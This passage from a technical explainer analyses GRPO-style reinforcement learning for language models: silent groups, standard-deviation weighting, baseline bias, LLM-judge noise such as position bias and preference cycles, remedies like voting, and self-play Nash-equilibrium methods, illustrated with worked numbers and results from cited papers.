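Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The formula gave an average silent-group rate of 44% at K = 8 and still 17% at K = 64. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula's assumptions fit this data well. The model had always failed or always succeeded on 11.2% of the problems, and for these the formula gives a silent-group rate of 100% at any group size.

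DAPO, another variant of GRPO, replaces silent groups with newly sampled ones. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, this required 3.5 times as many samples.

A prompt may still be useful even if one group of answers to it all received the same reward and so gave no training signal. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two models only on maths problems for which all eight sampled answers had been correct. Ordinary GRPO still raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 35.8 to 38.7 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The models had probably not fully mastered some of these problems. With a 95% success rate on a problem, a model makes at least one mistake in 34% of new groups of eight answers.

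The same experiments also changed the advantages of correct answers by changing which answers they were compared with. When the policy wrote two deliberately wrong answers for each group of eight, the average scores rose to 31.5 and 41.2. If the other six answers are correct, each has an advantage of +0.58, whereas each would have zero if all eight were correct. Non-zero advantages were not enough by themselves. Adding two imaginary rewards of 0 to each group also gave the correct answers positive advantages, but the larger model then scored 32.9, lower than before training.

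### How the standard deviation weights prompts

A silent group is the extreme case of Bay and Yearick's result that a prompt's update is a contrast between its right and wrong answers, multiplied by s. This group-standard-deviation identity, as they call it, follows from the advantages above. Let g₊ be the average of ∇ log π(y) over the correct answers in a group and g₋ the average over the wrong ones. The k correct answers contribute k · √((K − k)/k) · g₊, which equals √(k(K − k)) · g₊. The wrong answers contribute −√(k(K − k)) · g₋. Dividing the sum by K gives the group's update:

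s · (g₊ − g₋).

The identity also shows how much extra weight dividing by s gives to easy and hard prompts. In very large groups, s approaches √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it multiplies a prompt's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. On Big-Math, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would contribute 24.7% of the total update with the division, compared with 13.9% without it.

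Small groups weaken this effect because the same prompts often produce silent groups. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with K = 8, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. They calculate that a group of eight answers produces 93% of the large-group update when p is 0.5, but only 54% when p is 0.05. Reaching 95% takes 11 answers when p is 0.5 and 69 when p is 0.05.

These averages assume a simple policy with one adjustable number per prompt. The identity holds for any policy, but only when rewards are right-or-wrong and only for the first update after sampling.

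### Whether the group mean is a biased baseline

The group mean is an estimate of the policy's success rate from only K answers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, examine how accurate it is in groups that are not silent. (This is a different team from the one behind Tournament-GRPO.) They leave out the division by s and define the true advantage as the reward minus the policy's actual success rate p. On a hard prompt with p = 0.1, a correct answer should therefore get 0.90 and a wrong one −0.10. In non-silent groups of eight, the expected advantages are instead

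correct: (K − 1)(1 − p) / (K(1 − p^(K−1))) = 0.79

wrong: −(K − 1)p / (K(1 − (1 − p)^(K−1))) = −0.17.

On easy prompts, the pattern reverses. At p = 0.9, a wrong answer gets −0.79 instead of the correct −0.90. Yang and colleagues argue that a model can therefore learn too little from hard prompts and exploit easy ones too much.

Nearly all of the drop from 0.90 to 0.79 occurs because the group mean includes the answer's own reward. This multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K, and with K = 8, 7/8 of 0.90 is 0.79. The effect occurs with or without silent groups, and a slightly higher learning rate would compensate for it.

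Excluding silent groups raises the average baseline for wrong answers from 0.09 to 0.17. When one answer in a group is wrong, at least one of the other seven is correct 52% of the time, and otherwise the group is silent. When the group is not silent, the expected number of correct answers among the seven is 1.34, compared with 0.7 across all cases.

As Yang and colleagues state, the group mean is unbiased over all groups, including silent ones. Silent groups contribute nothing to the update, so excluding them changes only the size of the average update, not its direction. At p = 0.1, 57% of groups are not silent, and their average update is 1.54 times the true gradient of the success rate (7/8 ÷ 0.57). Each correct answer in these groups gets too small an advantage, but correct answers make up 17.6% of the answers instead of 10%. The bias in individual advantages therefore doesn't mean that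 hard prompts receive too weak an update overall.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction that gives correct answers more weight, and wrong answers less, on prompts harder than the policy's recent average, and does the opposite on easier prompts. The correction raised GRPO's average score on five maths benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.6 to 52.5 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The extra weight on rare successes may have helped even if the original advantages were not biased.

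### Poor answers among worse ones

With right-or-wrong rewards, a wrong answer can never get a positive advantage, because its reward of 0 can't exceed the group mean. With graded scores, a wrong answer can get a positive advantage. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, consider tasks that have objectively correct answers but whose scores are an unreliable measure of correctness. Suppose a negative score means failure, and a group contains one answer with a score of −0.2 and seven with −0.8. The mean is −0.725, so the first answer gets an advantage of +0.525 (before any division by s), and training makes this failure more probable.

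CoRPO (Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization) prevents this by setting a minimum for the baseline:

baseline = the larger of the group mean and a fixed correctness threshold.

With a threshold of 0, the advantages in the example are −0.2 and −0.8, so all eight failures become less probable. Once the group mean exceeds the threshold, CoRPO works like GRPO. Garg and colleagues report that models trained on coding did better at maths when trained with CoRPO rather than GRPO, and that the same was true of models trained on maths and tested on coding.

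The argument covers only poorly calibrated rewards and objective correctness, and it leaves the choice of threshold open. If the scores measured quality accurately, favouring the less bad of two failures would be a normal way for a weak policy to improve.

This correction doesn't work with within-group win rates, because no win rate corresponds to an acceptable answer. The best of eight unacceptable travel plans still wins all seven of its comparisons. The threshold would have to come from a judge that scores each plan by itself or compares it with a fixed reference.

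## How much of the reward is noise from the judge?

The calculations so far assumed a judge that always recognises the better answer, but real judges make mistakes. They sometimes reverse a verdict when they see the same two answers again, favour the answer in a particular position, favour long answers or a familiar style, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons and mainly slow training down, but a policy can learn to exploit a steady preference for long answers, which doesn't average out.

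### How researchers measure judge errors

The simplest way to measure this noise is to repeat an identical comparison and check whether the verdict changes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this with 16 judge models, running each comparison three to five times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 and switched off the models' built-in reasoning. On a scale where 1 means identical verdicts, average reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert human verdicts, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set labelled for objective correctness. Judges are less stable at higher temperatures. In earlier tests cited in the paper, verdicts repeated more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

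Swapping the two answers, a test for position bias, changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, the harder set, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. These rates don't show whether a judge favours one position overall, so Norman and colleagues also measured how far the first answer's share of wins across both orders was from 50%, this time with 21 judges on MT-Bench. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

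Qwen 3 8B also had the highest repeat reliability, at 0.992. The two results are compatible because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini had similar biases on MT-Bench, at 4.1 and 4.7 points, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found a large difference between them on SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary was shown second in 794 of these and whichever was shown first in only one. GPT-4o-mini gave order-dependent verdicts on 329 pairs and chose whichever summary was shown second in 273. *DIAL* (2026) cites earlier evidence that order effects vary with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026),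 they are strongest when the two answers are close in quality. This is a problem for a training judge, because all the answers in a group come from the same policy and are therefore likely to be similar in quality.

Scoring answers separately doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges on four datasets and found that they favoured scores at certain positions in the list of possible scores.

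The evidence on length is more reassuring. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with much larger effects in studies from around 2023, but warn that they used only one set of judging instructions. The correlation also doesn't control for answer quality. A more direct test would be to pad an answer without adding content and see whether it wins more often.

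There is less evidence on style. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites work showing that judges favour text they wrote themselves, and possibly any text they find predictable.

### Counting cycles

With a full round-robin, the number of cycles follows from the answers' win counts. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula. If answer i wins wᵢ comparisons, the number of cyclic triples is

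T = K(K − 1)(K − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term is the total number of triples, which is 56 for K = 8. At most 20 of these can be cyclic, so the coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/20, which equals 1 for a strict order. In the earlier example, where A, B and C form a cycle and all beat the other five answers, there is one cycle and the coefficient is 0.95. A judge that flips a coin produces 14 cycles on average, which gives 0.30, so a coefficient near 0.30 for a group of eight indicates guessing.

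Random errors alone can produce cycles. If a judge picks the better of any two answers with probability q, independently each time, three answers form a cycle with probability q(1 − q), which is 9% for a judge that is right 90% of the time. Other cycles persist when the judge repeats its comparisons, for example if it applies different criteria to different pairs.

Pokharel and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ranking homeless households and emergency patients by urgency. Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings varied least between runs on all four, yet it produced the most cycles on three. So neither a low cycle count nor a repeatable ranking guarantees the other. These models are far smaller than typical training judges such as Qwen3-Max, so their cycle rates may not apply to those judges.

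Cycles are hard to remove by rewording the instructions. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 produced many cycles, and that six prompt templates tried in earlier experiments had helped little. Pokharel and colleagues cite evidence that cycles are more common among items of similar quality.

### How much of the spread is noise

For ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues compared judge noise with the spread of scores within a group of answers. During training, they had the judge give a pointwise score to each answer to one example query. The standard deviation of these scores is σ_group. They then had the judge score each answer repeatedly, and σ_noise measures how much the scores for the same answer varied. σ_noise and σ_group were of comparable size.

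This is worse than it may seem, because the spread from a single round of scoring already includes noise. If the errors are independent of quality,

σ²_group = σ²_true + σ²_noise,

where σ_true is the spread of actual quality. If σ_noise equalled σ_group, there would be no real differences left. But the measurement covers only one query, which Zhang and colleagues chose as an illustration.

The collapse of discrimination described earlier means that σ_true in this formula shrinks as the policy's answers become more alike. Zhang and colleagues argue that the noise may increase at the same time, because length or chance more easily affects the judge's choice when the answers differ little in substance.

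Developers can check this on their own data, for pointwise or comparison-based rewards, by measuring repeat agreement, the correlation between two independent scorings of the same group:

1. Save the K answers to a prompt, so that both scorings use exactly the same text.
2. Compute all K rewards, then compute them again with fresh judge calls.
3. Subtract the group mean from each set of rewards to get a₁ … a_K and b₁ … b_K.
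4. Calculate Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²).

Suppose the first scoring ranks four travel plans A, B, C, D and the second ranks them B, A, D, C. With evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0, the repeat agreement is 0.6. Taking the sums in step 4 over many groups is better, because one small group gives only a rough estimate.

If the noise in the two scorings is independent, repeat agreement estimates σ²_true/σ²_group, the share of the group's variance that comes from repeatable differences. If σ_noise is 70% of σ_group, that share would be 0.51. The second scoring should use a new random order for each pair and, in a tournament, a new draw, because otherwise position bias and lucky pairings count as agreement. Even with these changes, a constant preference for long answers counts as agreement, so a reward with high repeat agreement is stable but may still be wrong.

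### Whether comparisons solve the problem

ArenaRL's ranks remove the compression of scores, but the judge still has to order answers that it can't tell apart. If all eight answers are equally good, their order is random, and the advantages still run from +1.53 to −1.53. Comparisons reduce the noise only if the judge orders similar answers more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them separately.

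The effect of a weak judge is easiest to calculate for groups of two. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 if we don't divide by s. Suppose the judge picks the better answer 60% of the time. The better answer's average advantage is then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 − 0.01) = 0.49. After n comparisons, the standard error of the average is 0.49/√n, so it takes about 96 comparisons for an average of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero.

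Training rarely produces the same two answers 96 times. But if the better answers to many prompts share a feature, such as checking opening hours, then comparisons across those prompts all reinforce that feature, and one large batch may be enough.

The table gives the number of comparisons for other levels of accuracy. The last three columns describe a round-robin of eight answers, with the same accuracy for every pair.

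| Judge picks the better answer | Comparisons needed in groups of two | Cyclic triples | Best answer gets a negative advantage | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 396 | 25% | 39% | 0.03 |
| 60% | 96 | 24% | 29% | 0.11 |
| 75% | 12 | 19% | 7% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 3 | 9% | 0.3% | 0.84 |

The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched the JudgeBench labels in 64.5% of cases (Qwen 3 8B) to 96.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). In training, a judge's accuracy falls towards 50% as the answers it compares become indistinguishable.

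### Group scaling and batch scaling

For pointwise scores, batch scaling is another way to keep small differences from producing large advantages. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward, as GRPO does, but divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the whole batch instead of the group's.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the difference between group and batch scaling. Under group scaling, the squared advantages in every non-silent group add up to the same total, however small the reward differences. Even if those differences are no larger than the noise, the advantages are full-sized, and their signs are random. Under batch scaling, a group whose rewards vary little also gets small advantages. In the earlier example, with one plan scored at 0.82 and seven at 0.80, group scaling gives the first plan an advantage of +2.65.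 Batch scaling would give it +0.18 if the standard deviation across the batch were 0.1.

It is less certain whether this improves training. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films, books and music to Reddit users. In one version, the reward for a title was the share of respondents who had named it. With group scaling, a title named by one of 40 people could get as large an advantage as a title named by all 40. One run with this reward became unstable. After they added a control on list length, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with group scaling recovered 22.5% of the titles people had named, slightly more than the 22.0% recovered with batch scaling. They therefore describe the amplification as a worst case. The noise in their reward came from which people happened to reply, not from a judge, so the result may not apply to judge errors.

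Batch scaling makes no difference for strict rankings. The rewards have the same standard deviation in every group (0.33 for K = 8), so the standard deviation of the whole batch is also the same. Forcing the answers into an order discards the information that batch scaling depends on.

Raw win rates retain some of the judge's noise. When a judge guesses among eight equally good answers, its choices form cycles that pull the win rates together, typically to a standard deviation of about 0.19. In a batch where most groups have a clear order, batch scaling would make the guessed group's advantages a little under 60% as large as those of a clearly ordered group. ArenaRL and GRPO both restore them to full size, ArenaRL by converting win rates into ranks and GRPO by dividing by s.

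### Remedies and their cost

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. If the judge gives scores, as in ArenaRL, a fixed bonus for the first position cancels out when each answer's scores from the two orders are added. If the judge only picks a winner, two conflicting verdicts can count as half a win for each answer. Choosing one order at random for each pair avoids the extra calls. This prevents position bias from systematically favouring any answer, but turns it into random noise.

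*RRC* (Ranking-based Reward Construction; Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses majority voting to reduce random errors: the judge repeats each comparison, and the more common verdict is kept. If each vote is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of eight votes is right 71% of the time, with ties broken at random. The earlier calculation would then require about 19 pairs of answers instead of 96, but 149 judge calls.

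Using the share of votes as the reward would be more efficient, needing only 12 pairs and 96 calls, because a 5–3 result would count for less than an 8–0. Voting doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. At temperature 0, the extra votes would mostly repeat the first one.

Voting can still leave cycles, which RRC removes with a conflict adjustment that looks for the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Finding the exact solution can be slow, so the algorithm accepts verdicts from the largest margin to the smallest, overruling any that conflict with those already accepted. Suppose A beats B by 8–0, B beats C by 7–1 and C beats A by 5–3. The first two verdicts imply that A is better than C, so the algorithm overrules the third. This step needs no further judge calls, but it also turns verdicts that are mostly guesswork into a strict order, which gives that guesswork full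 weight.

Wang and colleagues tested eight votes per comparison while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used two sizes of judge, trained the policy with and without explicit reasoning, and built rewards from comparisons either within the group or with answers by a fixed reference model. Across five benchmarks, 38 of the 40 scores rose, and the average gain over all 40 was 1.2 points. The improvement was consistent but small for eight times as many judge calls, and further votes brought diminishing gains. They added the conflict adjustment to voting only for comparisons within the group, but the average gain was about the same for both kinds of comparison, so the adjustment may contribute little.

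Repeating a tournament, as in Tournament-GRPO, also reduces the effect of random judge errors. In a single knockout, the best of eight answers has to win three matches, so it wins the tournament only 22% of the time if the judge is right 60% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a coin flip. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the figure is 73%. A repeat may match some of the same pairs again, which adds almost no information if the judge runs at temperature 0 and sees the two answers in the same order.

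## What does training on such rewards optimise?

Suppose the judge makes no errors. Training on right-or-wrong rewards then raises the policy's success rate. Training on within-group win rates also changes the policy, but the average reward stays at 1/2. Each update changes the standard for later answers, because the judge compares each answer with others from the same policy.

### An answer's own reward and its effect on the others

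Gao and colleagues separate two consequences of writing an answer y. The first is the own value mentioned earlier, own(y), which is the expected reward of y over random groupmates. The second is its externality, ext(y), which is the expected total reward of the K − 1 groupmates when y is in their group.

A maths checker scores each answer independently, so ext(y) is the same for every y. When rewards are win rates, a strong answer has a low ext(y) because it beats the other answers in its group, which lowers their rewards.

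The identity that Gao and colleagues prove says that several common training methods push the policy, on average, in the direction

average over sampled answers of (own(y) + α · ext(y)) · ∇ log π(y).

Apart from a positive factor that affects only the step size, the methods differ in the weight α.

| Update | Weight α on the groupmates' rewards |
|---|---|
| True gradient of the group's average reward | +1 |
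| REINFORCE without a group baseline | 0 |
| RLOO, and GRPO without the division by s | −1/(K − 1) |

The proof takes three steps:

1. In RLOO, the advantage of y is its reward minus the sum of its groupmates' rewards divided by K − 1.
2. Hold y fixed and average over all the groupmates that the policy could have written. The reward of y becomes own(y) and the sum becomes ext(y), so the expected advantage is own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1). GRPO's advantages differ from these only by a constant factor.
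3. For the true gradient, making y more probable changes the group's total reward through y's own reward and through those of its groupmates. Both count fully, so α is +1.

Adding a constant to the bracket doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's answers. The weight α therefore has no effect on the expected gradient for pointwise rewards, whose ext(y) is constant.

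When ext(y) varies, GRPO's negative weight favours answers that lower their groupmates' rewards. Gao and colleagues describe this as a game in which each answer's payoff is its own reward minus the mean reward of its groupmates. The payoffs in a group add up to zero.

The proof assumes independent samples and a reward that treats all the other samples in the group alike. A round-robin or a randomly drawn knockout meets these conditions. ArenaRL's seeded tournament doesn't fully meet them, because the greedy anchor is not a random sample.

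### What the identity implies for win rates

For win rates, own(y) is p(y), the probability that y beats a fresh answer from the policy. The rewards in a group always add up to K/2, so ext(y) = K/2 − p(y). The bracket becomes

true gradient: p(y) + K/2 − p(y) = K/2

GRPO: p(y) − (K/2 − p(y))/(K − 1) = K/(K − 1) · p(y) − a constant.

The true gradient is zero because the average can't change. GRPO instead pushes the policy towards answers that beat most of its current output. The factor K/(K − 1) is 2 for groups of two and 1.14 for groups of eight. Gao and colleagues consider it harmless when the win rate is the only reward, since it then changes only the step size. If a developer adds a pointwise reward, such as one for correct formatting, the win rate counts for 14% more than intended at K = 8 and twice as much as intended at K = 2.

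With a consistent judge, training moves the policy towards the best answer it can find. For example, say the judge prefers A to B and both to C, and the policy writes A, B and C 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. If a comparison between two copies of the same answer counts as half a win, their expected win rates are 0.90, 0.65 and 0.25. B's win rate is above 1/2, so training makes B more probable. Later, when C has disappeared and the policy writes A and B equally often, B's win rate is only 0.25 and training makes it less probable. A's win rate stays above 1/2 until A is the only answer left.

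Training a policy to win comparisons can lower its average quality. Suppose a policy can look up live prices for a travel plan. Plans without a lookup score 0.80. A lookup raises the score to 0.82 in 60% of cases and lowers it to 0.10 in the other 40%, and the policy can't predict which will happen. Plans with lookups beat plans without them 60% of the time, so training on win rates makes lookups more common until every plan has one. The average score then falls from 0.80 to 0.53.

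Pointwise scores would discourage lookups if GRPO didn't divide by s, the group's standard deviation. With the division, GRPO can mistakenly encourage them while they are rare. In a group of eight plans with one lookup, the lookup gets an advantage of +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails, which averages +0.53 at a 60% success rate.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the policy with the highest average score from a reward model may not be the one that wins most often, even if each answer's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their scores.

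### Adding a reward for diversity

Training towards the answers that win most often can leave a policy with very little variety. Some developers therefore add a bonus for answers that differ from their groupmates:

reward = quality + λ · (average distance to the other K − 1 answers).

Unlike a win, distance benefits both answers. If y is unusual, its own bonus rises and so do its groupmates' bonuses, by the same total amount. The true gradient counts both effects and gives the bonus a weight of 2. GRPO subtracts part of the second effect, leaving a weight of 1 − 1/(K − 1). The fraction of the bonus that remains is

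(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)),

which is 0 for K = 2, 1/3 for K = 4 and 3/7 for K = 8. It approaches 1/2 in very large groups but never reaches it. With two answers, the reason is easy to see. Both get the same bonus, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and two different good answers get the same zero advantages as two copies of one good answer.

For this reward, a developer can compensate by multiplying λ by 3 at K = 4 or by 7/3 at K = 8. No value of λ works at K = 2. If the reward multiplies quality by distance, as in the DARLING method, changing λ generally can't fully correct the update at any group size.

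Gao and colleagues propose a different correction, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with the change it causes in the group's mean reward:

Aᵢ = K · (mean reward of the group − mean reward of the group without answer i).

The algorithm recomputes the second mean as if answer i had never existed. For rewards built from pairwise distances, this needs no further model calls. A judge that scores the whole group together would need K extra calls. (Groups of two need a modified baseline, because the distance from a single answer to its groupmates is undefined.)

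Team-GRPO can't improve training on pure win rates. The group's mean win rate is 1/2 with or without answer i, so every advantage would be zero. Team-GRPO is for rewards that measure something the whole group achieves, whereas developers who use win rates want answers to compete.

### What happened in the diversity experiments

Gao and colleagues first tested the correction on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model answers as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the goal is to reproduce that country's distribution. The reward for an option is twice its share in the survey, minus the share of the other answers in the group that chose the same option.

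Suppose 60% of a country's respondents chose yes and 40% chose no. The theory predicts that GRPO will end at 100% yes with a group size of K = 2, 80% with K = 4 and 73% with K = 8. It predicts that Team-GRPO will end at 60% for every group size.

The errors measured on questions outside the training set followed this pattern. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the survey shares.

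| Training | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model's answers much less representative than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples chose the same option.

The second test used NoveltyBench, which draws ten answers to each open-ended prompt and counts how many are meaningfully different. Its utility score adds up the quality of the new answers and gives later ones less weight. The training reward multiplied quality by a term that grew with distance.

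| Training | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO at K = 2 chose 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. GRPO produced the better model for a user who reads only one answer, and failed only at the diversity that the reward was also meant to encourage. A separate evaluation with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge also found that GRPO gave better first answers and Team-GRPO gave more varied sets of answers.

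The identity is mathematical and doesn't depend on the model, but the experiments are less general. They come from a recent preprint and use only one model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and repeated each main NoveltyBench setting only three times. They didn't train a model on win rates in any of these experiments.

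### When the judge's preferences form a cycle

With pure win rates, the policy has a clear destination only if there is a best answer. Suppose instead that the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that the policy writes them with probabilities a, b and c. A beats B, loses to C and gets half a win against a copy of itself, so its expected win rate is b + a/2. Subtracting 1/2 gives the expected advantages:

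A: (b − c)/2, B: (c − a)/2, C: (a − b)/2.

All three are zero only if each answer has probability one third. From any other mixture, the policy keeps moving. If A is common, C does well because it beats A. Once C is common, B does well, and once B is common, A does well again.

The table shows how a policy moves through one such circle. Each step multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to twice its advantage, then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1.

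| Step | A | B | C | Answer with the highest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | C (+0.20) |
| 5 | 9% | 17% | 74% | B (+0.32) |
| 10 | 9% | 86% | 5% | A (+0.40) |
| 15 | 90% | 8% | 2% | C (+0.41) |

After 15 steps the policy again writes mostly A, but its three probabilities are further from equal thirds than at the start. Their product, which is largest at equal thirds, has fallen from 0.024 to 0.0012 and can never rise under this rule. A smaller step size slows the drift away from equal thirds but doesn't reverse it.

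In a real run, chance could end the circling. At step 15, about 87% of groups of eight contain no C. If C disappears completely, the policy settles on A, even though C would beat it every time.

Gao and colleagues show that GRPO's update on comparison-based rewards is usually not the gradient of any function. The update has a rotating component because one answer's gain in a comparison is the other's loss. There may therefore be no quantity that every step tends to increase.

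A judge can be consistent about some answers and cyclic about others. In the earlier example, A, B and C form a cycle and all beat five other answers. The update removes the five worse answers and then cycles among A, B and C, so training can improve the answers before it starts cycling.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed this kind of movement in a simulated four-legged robot. They divided the area around its starting point into slices and defined a preference under which each slice lost to the next one around the circle. Over the course of training, the robot's final position repeatedly moved in full circles around the starting point. They designed this preference to be cyclic, so the experiment doesn't show how often a language model would behave this way.

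### The equilibrium that self-play aims for

In the cyclic example, a policy that writes A, B and C equally often has a special property. No other policy can beat it in more than half of comparisons on average. Munos and colleagues make this the goal of training, which they call Nash learning from human feedback. They look for the policy π with the best result against its strongest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

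The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is to write that answer every time. If the answers beat each other in a cycle, the equilibrium is to choose among them at random.

A mixture can also be a reasonable response to disagreement among people. Munos and colleagues describe three almost equally large groups whose combined preferences over three answers form a cycle. A conventional reward model scores one answer slightly higher, and training makes the policy produce only that answer. A tiny change in the group sizes can switch the policy to a different answer. The equilibrium policy produces all three answers in nearly equal shares, which change only slightly when the group sizes do.

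Swamy and colleagues call the same solution a Minimax Winner. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), uses the within-group win rate as the reward. They prove that a single policy playing against itself is enough, because both sides of the game have the same options and opposite payoffs. If one option beats all others by a clear margin, their error bound shrinks roughly as 1/T over T steps, instead of the usual 1/√T.

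Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Their method, SPPO, approximates the update used in the table above, estimating each win rate from K sampled answers. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by more than 11 points, to 28.53%. So self-play can produce a better final model in practice.

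The guarantees for both methods, however, apply to the average of all the policies over training. In the cyclic example, averaging the policies from step 0 to step 14 gives 30% A, 40% B and 30% C, which is fairly close to equal thirds. The strongest opponent wins 55% of comparisons against this average, but 91% against the policy at step 15.

To use the average, a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each answer. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) rejects this as impractical because it requires storing and running so many language models.

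### When the final policy converges

Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose final policy approaches the equilibrium, a property called last-iterate convergence. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD achieves this by changing both the opponent and the goal. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and a fixed reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The goal includes a penalty of strength τ on the KL divergence from the reference, which measures how far a policy's probabilities have moved from it. After T steps, the KL divergence between the penalised equilibrium and the final policy is at most

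8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

With τ = 0.1, about 8,000 steps guarantee a divergence of 0.1 or less. A weaker penalty brings the target closer to the original equilibrium but requires many more steps for the same guarantee.

Munos and colleagues tested the trained policies on text summarisation, using the larger model PaLM 2 to compare them. The best blend beat ordinary self-play in 59% of comparisons. The policy trained only against the fixed starting model beat that model 94% of the time but lost to the self-play policy in 79% of comparisons. The researchers used the same settings for every method and intended the results as an illustration, not as proof that one method is better.

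Optimistic multiplicative weights, or OMWU, needs no penalty. It first takes a trial step using the previous win rates, measures new win rates against the trial policy, and then uses these for the actual step. In a cycle, the actual step therefore responds to the answer that is about to become common. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that OMWU's final policy converges to an equilibrium, with the error eventually shrinking by a roughly constant factor at each step. In the paper's example of three answers with cyclic preferences, the policy oscillates for a while before this steady convergence begins.

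The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. This is unrealistic for a language model, because a meaningless string of words that loses to every sensible answer has zero probability in any equilibrium. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 result that the final policy can converge arbitrarily slowly under a broad class of methods including OMWU, even with only two options.

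Other papers study settings closer to how developers train language models, but they also identify difficulties. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies simple self-play with policies more realistic than a table of separate probabilities. It proves that the final policy converges with high probability, but finds that the process may be unstable and proposes a version with extra stabilisation. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard iterative approach can become exponentially worse as the KL penalty weakens, because the policy's own updates may not explore enough alternatives. It proposes a method that adds deliberate exploration to avoid this.

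If the judge's standard also changes during training, the guarantee may again cover only the average policy. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) lets the preference model change along with the policy, and proves that the average policy approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, provided the preference model stabilises quickly enough.

Pairwise win rates fit the two-player theory because an answer's expected reward depends only on its chance of beating one random opponent. With knockouts and whole-group scores, the reward can depend on several opponents at once, so the theory may not apply. For a related class of games with more than two players, *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) reports that no general theorem guarantees that self-play reaches an equilibrium, but proves that if gradient ascent converges to a policy, that policy is an equilibrium in which all players behave alike.

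The practical version of SPO by Swamy and colleagues returns whichever checkpoint performed best on validation data, rather than relying on the average or final policy.

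## Can the training reward curve show convergence?

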